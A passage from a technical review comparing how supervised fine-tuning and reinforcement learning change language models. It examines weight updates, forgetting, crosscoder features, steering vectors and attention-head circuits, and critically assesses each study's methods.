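| Ranking, averaging | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Ranking, TIES | 2.7% | 4.7% |

RL has an advantage on the puzzles but none on ranking.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the zero-sum property. They set the advantages of wrong answers to zero, so the remaining advantages no longer cancelled out. After the same number of steps, these models lost more when merged than ordinary RL models did. This supports the cancellation account, though the change also prevented the models from learning from their wrong answers.

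Ren and colleagues also moved each model in a random direction, by the same distance as merging had moved it. This had little effect on SFT or RL models, while moving an SFT model towards the merged one clearly hurt it. An update may therefore be harmless to another task because it is unrelated to that task. If so, RL would not need to give each skill its own special direction.

### A ladder from SFT to GRPO

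Liu and colleagues isolated the subtraction by changing one ingredient of training at a time. They compared four methods:

- **SFT** on the dataset's solutions.
- **Rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT)**, which trains on correct answers that a model wrote in advance. Each answer has its reward, 1 or 0, as its weight.
- **RFT with a baseline**, which uses the same stored answers but subtracts the group's average reward from each weight.
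- **GRPO**, which also samples new answers during training and adds clipping.

They trained eight Llama and Qwen models on two sets of mathematics problems, using LoRA and the same four learning rates for every method. To describe the shape of an update, they computed its effective rank from its singular values $\sigma_i$:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

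With their settings, this measure ranges from 1, if one direction accounts for the whole update, to 16, if all the available directions contribute equally. It fell under GRPO at every learning rate, but rose under SFT at the two middle rates after about 25 steps. RFT behaved like SFT, and RFT with a baseline behaved like GRPO. The methods split the same way on how quickly the main directions of the update change during training. At low learning rates, these directions changed faster in the two methods with a baseline.

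RFT with and without a baseline used identical answers, so the subtraction must have caused the difference between them. Neither measure depended much on who wrote the answers or whether they were fresh. The result also agrees with Shen and colleagues' measurements in the previous section, where the stable rank of the update grew during SFT and shrank during RL.

Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified model that learns from pairs of related inputs. Subtracting the pair's average removes most of what the two inputs have in common and keeps more of what distinguishes them. If the inputs have a correlation of 0.8 in directions that the pretrained model already uses and −0.5 in newly useful ones, the subtraction keeps $(1 - 0.8^2)/2 = 18\%$ of the squared error from the old directions and $(1 + 0.8 \times 0.5)/2 = 70\%$ of the part that mixes old and new. The common part keeps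 successive steps pointing in similar directions, so with most of it removed, noise changes the update's direction more easily.

In this model, training with a baseline works best at a lower learning rate, because subtraction removes more useful signal than noise. Results from language models fit this prediction. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Llama-3.2-1B did best under SFT at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-4}$, scoring 22.2%. Under GRPO it reached 7.6% at $5\times10^{-5}$ and fell to 1.3% at $5\times10^{-4}$. Subtraction might therefore protect old abilities indirectly, by requiring lower learning rates, at which any method forgets less. However, these runs don't separate the effect of the baseline from that of GRPO's other features, and Liu and colleagues did not measure forgetting.

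### Several losses on the same answers

Nikolich and colleagues attribute the difference between RL and SFT updates to on-policy sampling, not to the comparison of answers within a group. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with six methods, all using answers from the same teacher. Filtering out wrong answers barely changed the direction of the update, which had a similarity of 0.977 to the SFT update. The similarity was about 0.74 for an offline form of GRPO, but only 0.025 for online GRPO, which used the model's own fresh answers.

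The offline version added 0.1 to every advantage, so it wasn't a clean test. In the group of four above, without division by the standard deviation, the advantages become 0.6, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.4. The gradient is then (1, 1), so the shared direction is back and is as strong as the difference between answers. If all four answers are correct, each gets a weight of 0.1, which makes the update ordinary SFT with a smaller coefficient. Online GRPO also ran for fewer steps and, according to the listed settings, at a lower learning rate.

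Their results for DPO point towards cancellation instead. For each pair of answers, DPO's gradient is proportional to

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{better}} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x),$$

so the two weights add up to zero even though the teacher wrote both answers. Its update had a similarity of only about 0.06 to that of SFT. On GSM8K the original model scored 94.0, DPO 94.2, online GRPO 93.7, SFT 87.6 and offline GRPO 87.3. An offline method with zero-sum weights thus avoided SFT's loss. DPO also had a learning rate ten times lower and about a fortieth of the training examples, either of which could explain the result. And these scores are for mathematics, the subject of the training, so they don't measure forgetting on other tasks.

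### Update shape and forgetting

The earlier studies of RL's components did measure forgetting, and their results group the methods differently. The table combines the ladder with the findings of Chen and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues.

| Method | Who writes the answers | Average subtracted | Shape of the LoRA update | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher or dataset | No | Like SFT | Often heavy |
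| RFT (Self-SFT) | A model, in advance | No | Like SFT | Often heavy |
| RFT with a baseline | A model, in advance | Yes | Like GRPO | Not measured |
| REINFORCE | The model, during training | No | Not measured | Little in most tests |
| GRPO | The model, during training | Yes | Like GRPO | Little |

Subtracting the average reward shapes the update, but forgetting depends more on whether the model trains on answers it has just generated. REINFORCE doesn't subtract a baseline, yet models trained with it forget little, so subtraction can't be necessary for keeping old abilities. It may not be sufficient either. SimPO also contrasts correct answers with wrong ones, and models trained with it forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. However, the correct and wrong answers came from different sources, so they may have had little in common to cancel.

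With stored answers, subtraction might even increase forgetting. If the initial model $\pi_0$ wrote them, the expected shared part is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

which pulls the model back towards its starting point. A baseline removes this pull. In practice the pull may be weak, because a few stored answers represent the initial model poorly.

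*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of interference that doesn't depend on subtracting an average from sampled rewards. It assumes that the correct answer to every question is one of two meanings, each with several wordings. For a given model and prompt, SFT and RL change the balance between the two meanings in the same direction, with RL's step scaled by the current probability of a correct answer. But SFT also trains the model to favour the teacher's preferred wordings, while RL rewards every correct wording equally. A model that starts with no preference among wordings never develops one under RL if training follows the exact gradient.

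A preference about wording can cause a wrong answer. Suppose every wording of "yes" scores 1.0 on a prompt where "yes" is correct, and the wordings of "no" average 0.6. If SFT has taught the model to favour one wording of "no", that wording might score 1.1 and win, although "yes" still has the higher average. The preference can carry over from prompts where "no" was right because prompts within a task are similar. Liang and colleagues prove that this causes errors on a previously mastered task after brief SFT, even if every demonstration is correct, provided that the teacher's preference about wording is stronger for one meaning than for the other. Under the same conditions, RL causes no errors.

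This proof doesn't need a separate baseline, because the exact gradient of the expected reward already subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward. The theory assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed and that it starts with no preference between wordings. Real language models start with strong preferences, and in the earlier example with three answers, RL strengthened the model's preference for its favourite wording.

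## Internal features that appear, vanish or survive

Weight updates show how much and in which directions training changed a model's weights, but not what happened to the signals inside it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared those signals feature by feature in SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the 47,000 mathematics problems from the study by Huan and colleagues. They again used solutions from Qwen3-32B for SFT and GRPO without a KL penalty for RL.

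On five multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the smaller model averaged 38.0 before training, 32.6 after SFT and 47.8 after RL. The larger model averaged 53.7, 40.8 and 55.6. Most of each model's forgetting after SFT was on one test. The smaller model fell from 78.5 to 51.8 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and the larger model fell from 77.6 to 30.1 on CommonsenseQA. Shi and colleagues attribute the differences between the SFT and RL versions solely to the training method, although the learning rate was 50 times higher for SFT than for RL.

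### One list of features for several models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a model's activations as a sum of a few features, picked from a long list that it has learned from data. A crosscoder does this for several models at once with a single list. Write $a^{(i)}(x)$ for the activations of model $i$ at one layer and one token $x$. From the activations of all the models together, the crosscoder computes a strength $f_k(x) \ge 0$ for each feature $k$, and most of these strengths are zero. It then rebuilds each model's activations from the same strengths:

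$$\hat a^{(i)}(x) = \sum_k f_k(x)\, d_k^{(i)} + b^{(i)}$$

Here $d_k^{(i)}$ is the direction that stands for feature $k$ in model $i$, and $b^{(i)}$ is a constant. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \big\|a^{(i)}(x) - \hat a^{(i)}(x)\big\|^2 + \beta \sum_k f_k(x) \sum_i \big\|d_k^{(i)}\big\|.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the strength of each active feature and the lengths of its directions. It keeps few features active and shrinks $d_k^{(i)}$ if feature $k$ helps little in reconstructing model $i$.

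The lengths therefore indicate which model a feature belongs to. Shi and colleagues divide the length of a feature's direction in one model by the sum of its lengths in all three, and call the result the Model Attribution Score. A feature with lengths of 0.2 in the base model, 1.4 in the SFT model and 0.4 in the RL model has scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, so it belongs mostly to the SFT model. A similar score compares the base model with one fine-tuned model, and runs from 0 (base model only) to 1 (fine-tuned model only), with 0.5 for a feature both share equally.

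A single crosscoder for all three models learns one shared list of features, so the SFT and RL models can be compared directly. It can also show whether a feature that is new in the SFT model is new in the RL model too. Separate crosscoders for SFT and RL could do neither, because each would learn its own list, and feature 500 on one list would have no connection to feature 500 on the other.

### Features that seem new or lost

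In the two-model comparisons, most features scored close to 0.5 after either SFT or RL. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, some close to 1, and a smaller group near 0 that the SFT model had apparently stopped using. RL produced few features at either end. The three-model crosscoder and the two-model crosscoders for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same contrast. Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT adds many specialised features and drops some of the base model's, while RL mostly adjusts how strongly a model uses the features it already has.

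This measure is much finer than the averaged activation drift discussed earlier, which failed to explain forgetting, but it relies on the crosscoder assigning features to the right models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that crosscoders with this kind of loss often misassign features, and identified two causes.

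The penalty can erase a weak direction altogether. Suppose a concept has strength $c$ in a model and the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength $u$. Minimising $(c-u)^2 + \beta u$ gives $u = c - \beta/2$, or zero if $c$ is below $\beta/2$. Shi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2. If a concept had strength 3.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.8 in the base model, the crosscoder would rebuild it with strengths 2.0 and 0, so it would look new even though the base model already had it.

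The other cause is that the loss is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If a concept has a strength of 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models, a shared feature adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the loss. A base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature that are active on the same texts together add 1 + 1 = 2, and they rebuild the activations equally well. One unchanged concept can therefore appear as one lost feature and one new feature, the combination Shi and colleagues report for SFT.

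To detect such errors, Minder and colleagues take the direction of a supposedly new feature and compute the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. If the base model's multiple is close to zero, the feature is probably new. If the two multiples are about equal, the base model already had the feature. They also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch instead of penalizing length. In the table, a label counts as false if the base model's multiple is more than 0.6 times the fine-tuned model's.

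| Fine-tuned model | "New" features, length penalty | Of these, false | "New" features, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, RL on reasoning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

For the Gemma chat model, BatchTopK also cut the number of base-only features, which would count as lost, from 1,437 to 5. But it may undercount features specific to one model, because a feature that helps a little with both models can crowd out one that helps a lot with a single model.

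Shi and colleagues used the length penalty and did not check their labels in this way, so many of SFT's "new" and "lost" features may not really be new or lost. But the artefact affects crosscoders for both SFT and RL, so it can't easily explain why SFT had so many more of these features. SFT probably did change features more than RL did, by altering their strengths or the contexts in which they are active, and some of these changes then showed up in the crosscoder as features appearing or vanishing.

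Minder and colleagues' stricter counts also suggest that RL adds few new features. With BatchTopK and a threshold of 0.4, they found 2 new features in the RL model, 55 in the medical model and 979 in the Gemma chat model. But these models differ in much more than the training method, and the RL model started from one that had already gone through SFT on reasoning traces.

### How much two runs of the same training differ

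Some of the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one is due to chance, because repeating the training would produce a slightly different model. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* by using each method several times to train Qwen3-1.7B to call software functions. With one fixed sparse autoencoder per layer, trained on the base model, they recorded which pairs of features, one from an earlier layer and one from a later layer, were active together on ordinary text. They defined the distance between two models as 1 minus the Jaccard overlap of the models' 10,000 strongest pairs.

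| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 |
| GRPO on all weights, 100–300 steps | 0.034–0.039 | 0.035–0.039 |

The SFT models were clearly further from the base model than from one another. The GRPO models were not, although GRPO had improved the model's function calling. This result agrees with the contrast Shi and colleagues found and doesn't depend on assigning features to models. GRPO may still have made a small change common to all its runs that was lost in the variation. The experiment used short training runs and did not measure forgetting.

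Chen, Le and colleagues also looked at the pairs that SFT had dropped but all the GRPO runs had kept. Pairs carrying 63% of the dropped weight led to a single feature, which is active on most tokens and responds to numbers, blank space and markup. Switching off the earlier features in these pairs affected that later feature at least as strongly in the SFT model as in the base model. The features were active together less often, but the connection between them was intact. A feature or pairing that seems to vanish after SFT may therefore still be in the network.

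### Turnover during training

Shi and colleagues saved each model at five points during training and trained a separate crosscoder on each checkpoint paired with the base model. For each checkpoint, they listed the 50 features most specific to the fine-tuned model. The SFT lists overlapped heavily from early on, but RL lists from consecutive checkpoints shared almost nothing until late in training. The researchers infer that features stabilise early under SFT, while RL keeps changing which ones matter most.

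This test compares features from separately trained crosscoders, which don't generally correspond. The researchers built the three-model crosscoder because of this problem. Some features must still have corresponded, or the SFT lists would not have overlapped either. The crosscoders may have started from the same random values, which could explain the overlap. But few features are clearly specific to the RL model, so small errors in the scores could completely change which features make its top 50. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that many sparse autoencoder features fail to reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder, and that these unstable features carry little of the signal.

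Other studies avoid the mismatch by using the same features at every stage. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders jointly on several checkpoints from pre-training, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies one sparse autoencoder throughout an RL run. Comparing SFT and RL this way would show whether RL's turnover is real.

### Switching features off and on

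To find the features behind RL's gains, Shi and colleagues collected the questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong. For each feature, they averaged the difference in strength between the two models at the last token of each question. They kept the features whose average exceeded 20% of the highest average on each of the five tests, which left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger one.

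They then set these features to zero in the RL model, or to a high fixed value in the base model, and asked the same kind of questions again. They also ran two tests they had not used to choose the features, LogiQA (logic) and PIQA (everyday physics). The last column of the table shows the share of the base model's wrong answers that random guessing would correct.

| Test | 4B: right answers lost, features off | 4B: wrong answers corrected, features amplified | 7B: lost | 7B: corrected | Corrected by guessing |
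|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 46.2% | 36.3% | 21.9% | 12.5% | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% | 36.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 20% |
| HeadQA | 21.2% | 21.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 20–25% |
| SciQ | 14.0% | 38.0% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 25% |
| LogiQA | 24.5% | 23.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% | 25% |
| PIQA | 17.6% | 28.2% | 11.8% | 32.9% | 50% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that these features cause RL's general improvement, but their choice of questions almost guaranteed results in this direction. They used questions that the RL model had answered correctly and the base model had answered incorrectly, so any disturbance that changed some answers would lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On LogiQA and PIQA, amplifying the features corrected no more answers than guessing would. The larger model's results on SciQ and ARC-Challenge are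 well above guessing and harder to dismiss.

The selection also leaves out questions that the model answered correctly before RL but not after. On CommonsenseQA, the larger model's score fell from 77.6 to 76.1 after RL, so it lost more correct answers than it gained. Features chosen only from the gains can't explain RL's overall effect on that test. Shi and colleagues report no intervention results for the remaining questions, where amplifying the features might have made the base model's correct answers wrong.

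Both the main experiments and those in the appendix omit the obvious control, which is to disturb the same number of random features by the same amount. Fujisawa and Kondo ran a control of this kind in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, using Qwen3-4B and a version of it trained on mathematics with GRPO and LoRA. The features that their crosscoders assigned to only one of the two models reappeared with different random seeds. But in 100 paired comparisons, switching those features off had no detectably greater effect on the task than switching off random features of matching magnitude.

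This doesn't directly refute Shi and colleagues, because they chose features by their activity on questions that the model answered correctly only after RL. A test of that size could also miss a modest effect. Fujisawa and Kondo also trained crosscoders on two sets of activations from the base model alone. When the sets came from different halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many "model-specific" features as in the comparison with the GRPO model. Such features can therefore arise without any difference between models.

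### Knowledge or the form of the answer

Shi and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the knowledge these questions require and lacks only a signal to use it. This is plausible, because training on mathematics problems can hardly have taught the smaller model the common sense needed to raise its CommonsenseQA score from 20.1 to 50.5. But its starting score is about what guessing would give on a test with five options, as is its 23.6 on OpenBookQA, which has four. The model may have known many of the answers and failed to match them to the options.

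All seven tests are multiple-choice, and the researchers measured the 50 features at the last token, just before the model answers. The features might therefore control how the model answers a multiple-choice question rather than how well it reasons. This can't be the whole explanation for the larger model. It scored 77.6 on CommonsenseQA before any new training, so it could already handle the format, but it still lost 24% of the selected answers when the researchers switched off its 16 features.

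Research on other features supports the idea that a single feature can change how a model answers. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used GPQA questions to identify one such feature. Amplifying it improved scores on two other benchmarks but not on GPQA, probably because it starts step-by-step reasoning, which helps only on some tests.

*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B that other researchers had trained with RL to call software tools. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) notes that an ordinary crosscoder does not force any feature to belong to one model, so Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues used a type that reserves some features for each model. In a test with 40 prompts, amplifying one feature reserved for the RL model raised the share of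 prompts on which that model named an available tool by 65 percentage points. The features that best distinguished tool use from ordinary text responded more to the template of a tool call than to the general idea of using a tool.

Features can also respond to particular words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) inserted a few words associated with supposed reasoning features into texts that contained no reasoning, and between 45% and 90% of those features became active. Shi and colleagues argue that their own features should not depend on specific words, because they selected them by what happens when RL succeeds, but they did not test this by inserting words.

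Shi and colleagues changed features only in the RL and base models, so they showed that SFT's missing features accompany its lower scores, but not that the missing features cause the lower scores.

### Reasoning steps that the base model already has

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested directly whether SFT and RL add something that the base model lacks. They used four models trained with RL, four trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and one trained with SFT and then RL. For each, they tried to make the base model reason like its fine-tuned version without changing any weights:

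1. A sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features sorted the fine-tuned model's sentences into kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
2. For each kind, the researchers trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made its next token more like the fine-tuned model's.
3. The base model then solved new problems. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the fine-tuned model's activations determined which vector to add.

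On three sets of mathematics problems, this closed an average of 76% of the gap between the base and trained models for RL, but only 8% for SFT. (The published SFT average is 11%, which matches the individual results only if it includes the model trained with both methods.) The cleanest comparison is between two models that started from Qwen2.5-32B and solved about 97% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems after training. The base model solved 69% by itself, 95.5% with vectors from the RL model and 78.4% with vectors from the SFT model.

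This study did include random controls on two of the RL pairs. With random vectors of the same length in place of the trained ones, the base model did worse than it did without help. Choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while SFT teaches it new ones.

They acknowledge that the low figure for SFT may partly reflect a limit of the method, since better vectors might exist. The SFT models also disagreed with their base models more often, and the program had to steer 12% to 24% of the tokens, compared with 5% to 12% for the RL models. The result could therefore be another sign that SFT moves a model's predictions further from the base model's than RL does. It also covers only mathematics, and a model could learn new steps without losing old abilities.

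QwQ-32B, which was trained with SFT and then RL, resembled the SFT models. The vectors closed about 20% of its gap with the base model, the same as for the 32B SFT model, so the later RL had not made its reasoning easier to reproduce with the base model's own steps.

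## Attention heads before and after training

Attention heads help compute a model's features, so training may also cause forgetting by changing what individual heads do. Rojas Nunez and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 576 attention heads, on science questions using SFT and RL. The set of heads that contributed to its answers changed less under RL than under SFT, and they suggest this may help explain why RL causes less forgetting.

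### Finding heads with a learned mask

Their method uses pairs of prompts, an original and a source. For example, both may ask the same chemistry question, but the correct option is B in the original and D in the source. The model reads the original prompt, but the outputs of some attention heads are replaced with the ones they produced for the source. If the answer changes to D, those heads carry the information about which option is correct. Other pairs differ in the molecule or the type of question.

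To choose the heads, the method gives each head $h$ a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1, which mixes the two outputs:

$$\tilde a_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}$$

It then adjusts all the mask values to minimise

$$-\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid x, \tilde a) + \lambda \sum_h m_h,$$

where $y_{\text{target}}$ is the answer D in the example. The first term favours masks that change the answer to D, and the second adds a cost for every head that the mask swaps. During the search the values move towards 0 or 1, and the heads that end near 1 form the circuit.

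Faithfulness is the model's performance with only the circuit active, divided by the whole model's performance, so a value of 1 means the circuit accounts for the behaviour. Necessity is how much the log-probability of the answer drops when the researchers disrupt one head. Sufficiency is how much of the behaviour they recover by keeping only that head. A head can be necessary without being sufficient if it does one step of a longer computation.

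### A smaller circuit after SFT

Rojas Nunez and colleagues ran the search separately on the base, SFT and RL models. The last two rows of the table follow from their figures.

| | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 297 | about 265 | about 296 |
| Faithfulness | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Base-circuit heads retained | – | 52% | 68% |
| Expected from an unrelated mask | – | 46% | 51% |
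| Jaccard overlap with the base circuit | – | 0.38 | 0.52 |

After SFT, the model had a cluster of heads with both high necessity and high sufficiency. The RL model had fewer of these, and its heads were closer to the base model's on both measures. The researchers conclude that SFT concentrates the new task in a few specialist heads, while RL spreads it over many. Neither method mainly changed the heads that had mattered most before training. The correlation between a head's necessity and the change in its mask value was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL.

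Among models that answered fewer than 50% of science questions correctly, SFT and RL had similar effects on the circuit. Among models that scored above 65%, those trained with RL retained 15.8 percentage points more of the circuit than those trained with SFT, so the gap does not arise simply because RL models learned less.

### Overlap by chance and between repeated searches

Each circuit contains about half of the model's 576 heads, so even unrelated circuits would overlap a great deal. A random set of 265 heads, the size of the SFT circuit, would include on average 46% of any other set of heads, and a random set of 296, the size of the RL circuit, would include 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap therefore exceeds chance by about 6 points and the RL circuit's by about 17. The RL circuit's larger size accounts for about a third of the 16-point gap in raw overlap.

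The overlap between random masks of these sizes would typically vary by about 2 points, so both circuits share more heads with the base circuit than expected by chance. This assumes every head is equally likely to be picked. If the search tends to pick heads from the same layers in every model, unrelated circuits would overlap more. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of heads involved in sycophancy and lying, therefore also uses a test that accounts for how the heads are spread over the layers.

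A more serious problem is that two searches on the same model can give different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the examples used to find circuits in three unchanged models. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.561, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their circuits consist of a few connections between components and would share almost nothing by chance, whereas random masks of half the heads have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33. Their results are therefore not directly comparable with the SFT and RL overlaps, but both of those are below even the average for unchanged models.

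Searches of this kind find some real structure. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits of a fixed size had an instability of 0.27 across analysis choices, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report repeating any search, so the 52% and 68% are hard to interpret. If two searches on the base model shared only 70% of their heads, RL's 68% would mean training had changed almost nothing. If they shared 95%, RL would also have disrupted much of the circuit. The published figures also vary, with a plot of retention during training ending at 59.0% for SFT and 72.5% for RL. The 7-point difference between the two SFT figures is larger than SFT's excess over chance.

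The same uncertainty affects their definition of vulnerable heads, which are heads whose mask value is lower after SFT than after RL by some margin. Two noisy searches would produce some heads that meet this definition even if the models were identical.

### Preservation or repair

Rojas Nunez and colleagues started RL from the SFT model and trained it with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, without a KL penalty. If that starting model had retained 52% of the base circuit, RL must have restored heads to reach 68%. The result could then show that RL repairs some of SFT's damage rather than avoiding damage. The plot of retention during training does not resolve this question, because both curves start at 100%, although an RL run that began from the SFT model should have started lower. Training RL directly from the base model would remove the ambiguity.

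The circuit is also for chemistry questions, which are part of the new task. The researchers measured forgetting on other tests, such as MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval, but did not look for the circuits behind those abilities. We might expect a model that gets better at science questions to change the heads it uses for them, and this need not affect its ability to write code.

Circuits for different tasks share components, but many of these may not be attention heads. In a case study of Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that six task circuits share 17 components. Fourteen of these are MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. A mask over attention heads would miss damage to those blocks.

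Rojas Nunez and colleagues found that the RL model forgot less even though it had a larger KL divergence from the base model on the old tasks, a measure that the law in *RL's Razor* does not cover. The result is still surprising, because we might expect a model that kept its old abilities to answer old prompts much as before. The RL model could have changed its wording or format without becoming less accurate. The researchers did not publish the KL values or the scores on the old tasks, so the size of the discrepancy is unknown.

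### Different circuits for the same computation

Even a reliable difference between circuits would not prove that the model computes its answers differently. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a series of unrelated words, then the first five again, and must predict the sixth. They used rare words in some runs and common words in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

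The circuits for rare and common words contained different connections, but connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most word groups alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of word also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues showed that the method could detect real differences by testing it on small models trained to follow two separate rules.

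A better test of SFT would therefore be to run the base model's circuit inside the SFT model. If that circuit performed as well on the questions as the SFT model's own circuit, the 48% of base heads missing from the new circuit would not be evidence of a lost mechanism. The faithfulness scores in the table don't show whether it would, because each score measures a circuit only in the model it came from.

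### Heads that appear during training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with SFT and GRPO on the same mathematics problems, which avoided the problem of RL following SFT. Every 100 steps they estimated how much each connection between components mattered. The estimate multiplies the difference in a component's output between two texts by the sensitivity of the model's prediction to that output. They kept the strongest connections and listed the attention heads that appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the original model's.

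SFT added many heads, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training. GRPO added few, and these came and went as the reward rose and fell. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that RL changes the circuit less than SFT does, but in their study SFT shrank the circuit.

GRPO behaved differently on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where it had added many heads across the early and middle layers after 500 steps. Park and colleagues describe this pattern as closer to SFT and suggest that a model weaker at mathematics has to build broader skills. GRPO's learning rate was 40 times lower than SFT's in the main Qwen comparison and 200 times lower in the Llama one, so a low learning rate evidently does not guarantee few new heads.

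The comparison also mixes changes in the model with changes in the text. The original model's circuit came from the opening of its own answers, such as "To determine the molecular", while a trained model's circuit came from openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Different texts can activate different heads without any training. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), giving an unchanged model instructions or examples for the same task produced sets of task heads that were only 73% the same on average. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also reports distinct circuits for different prompt templates. SFT on long reasoning traces greatly changes a model's style, which could inflate the number of new heads counted for SFT.

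To check whether the new heads mattered, Park and colleagues set their outputs to zero. Switching off about ten of the heads that SFT had added sharply lowered scores on every benchmark, often to nearly zero. But this may only show that small models are fragile. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, switching off a few heads associated with trivia questions reduced all four mathematics and science scores to zero. Switching off the new reasoning heads lowered its AIME 2024 score only from 30.0 to 26.6, or about one problem out of 30. In the 7-billion-parameter version, doing so raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3.

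A gentler test replaced each selected head's output with its average instead of zero. In a pilot with the distilled 1.5B model, doing this to either reasoning heads or heads from the original model's circuit lowered the score on another mathematics competition from about 60 to about 50. By this measure, the reasoning heads were no more important than the original ones.

### Stronger and more evenly spread connections

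Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, compared public models of about 7 billion parameters before and after RL. They estimated the importance of connections between whole attention and MLP blocks while the models solved mathematics problems. In the three pairs trained with PPO or GRPO, the average connection generally became stronger, and importance was spread more evenly across connections. For DeepSeek's mathematics model, kurtosis, which is high when a few connections are far stronger than the rest, fell from 303 to 189 in one test on the MATH benchmark.

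This fits the claim that RL spreads a task over more of the network than SFT does. But all the RL models started from SFT models, and Zhang and colleagues did not include the models from before SFT, so the spread could be a return towards the original pattern or a further change. The spread is also not specific to on-policy training, because concentration fell in the pair trained with DPO too, although the other effects were weak or inconsistent there. Zhang and colleagues did not measure forgetting or overlap with an earlier circuit.

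### The same leading heads after SFT, RL and DPO

Gupta and Gupta (2026) provide the clearest counterexample in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They studied what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have memorised, and trained separate copies of the same starting models with SFT, GRPO and DPO. To find the heads that influence whether a model follows the prompt or the memorised fact, they switched off each head in turn and listed the eight with the largest effect.

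In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the model that Rojas Nunez and colleagues used, the eight heads ranked highest for contradictory prompts were the same before training and after each method. In the 1.5B version, all eight stayed in the top eight after GRPO, and seven did after SFT and after DPO. Two random sets of eight among 576 heads would share 0.1 heads on average. None of these heads were among the top eight for recalling facts from memory. In the 1.5B model, removing the heads for contradictory prompts reversed 84% of the model's choices on such prompts but under 1% on the recall task, so they were not heads that every task needs.

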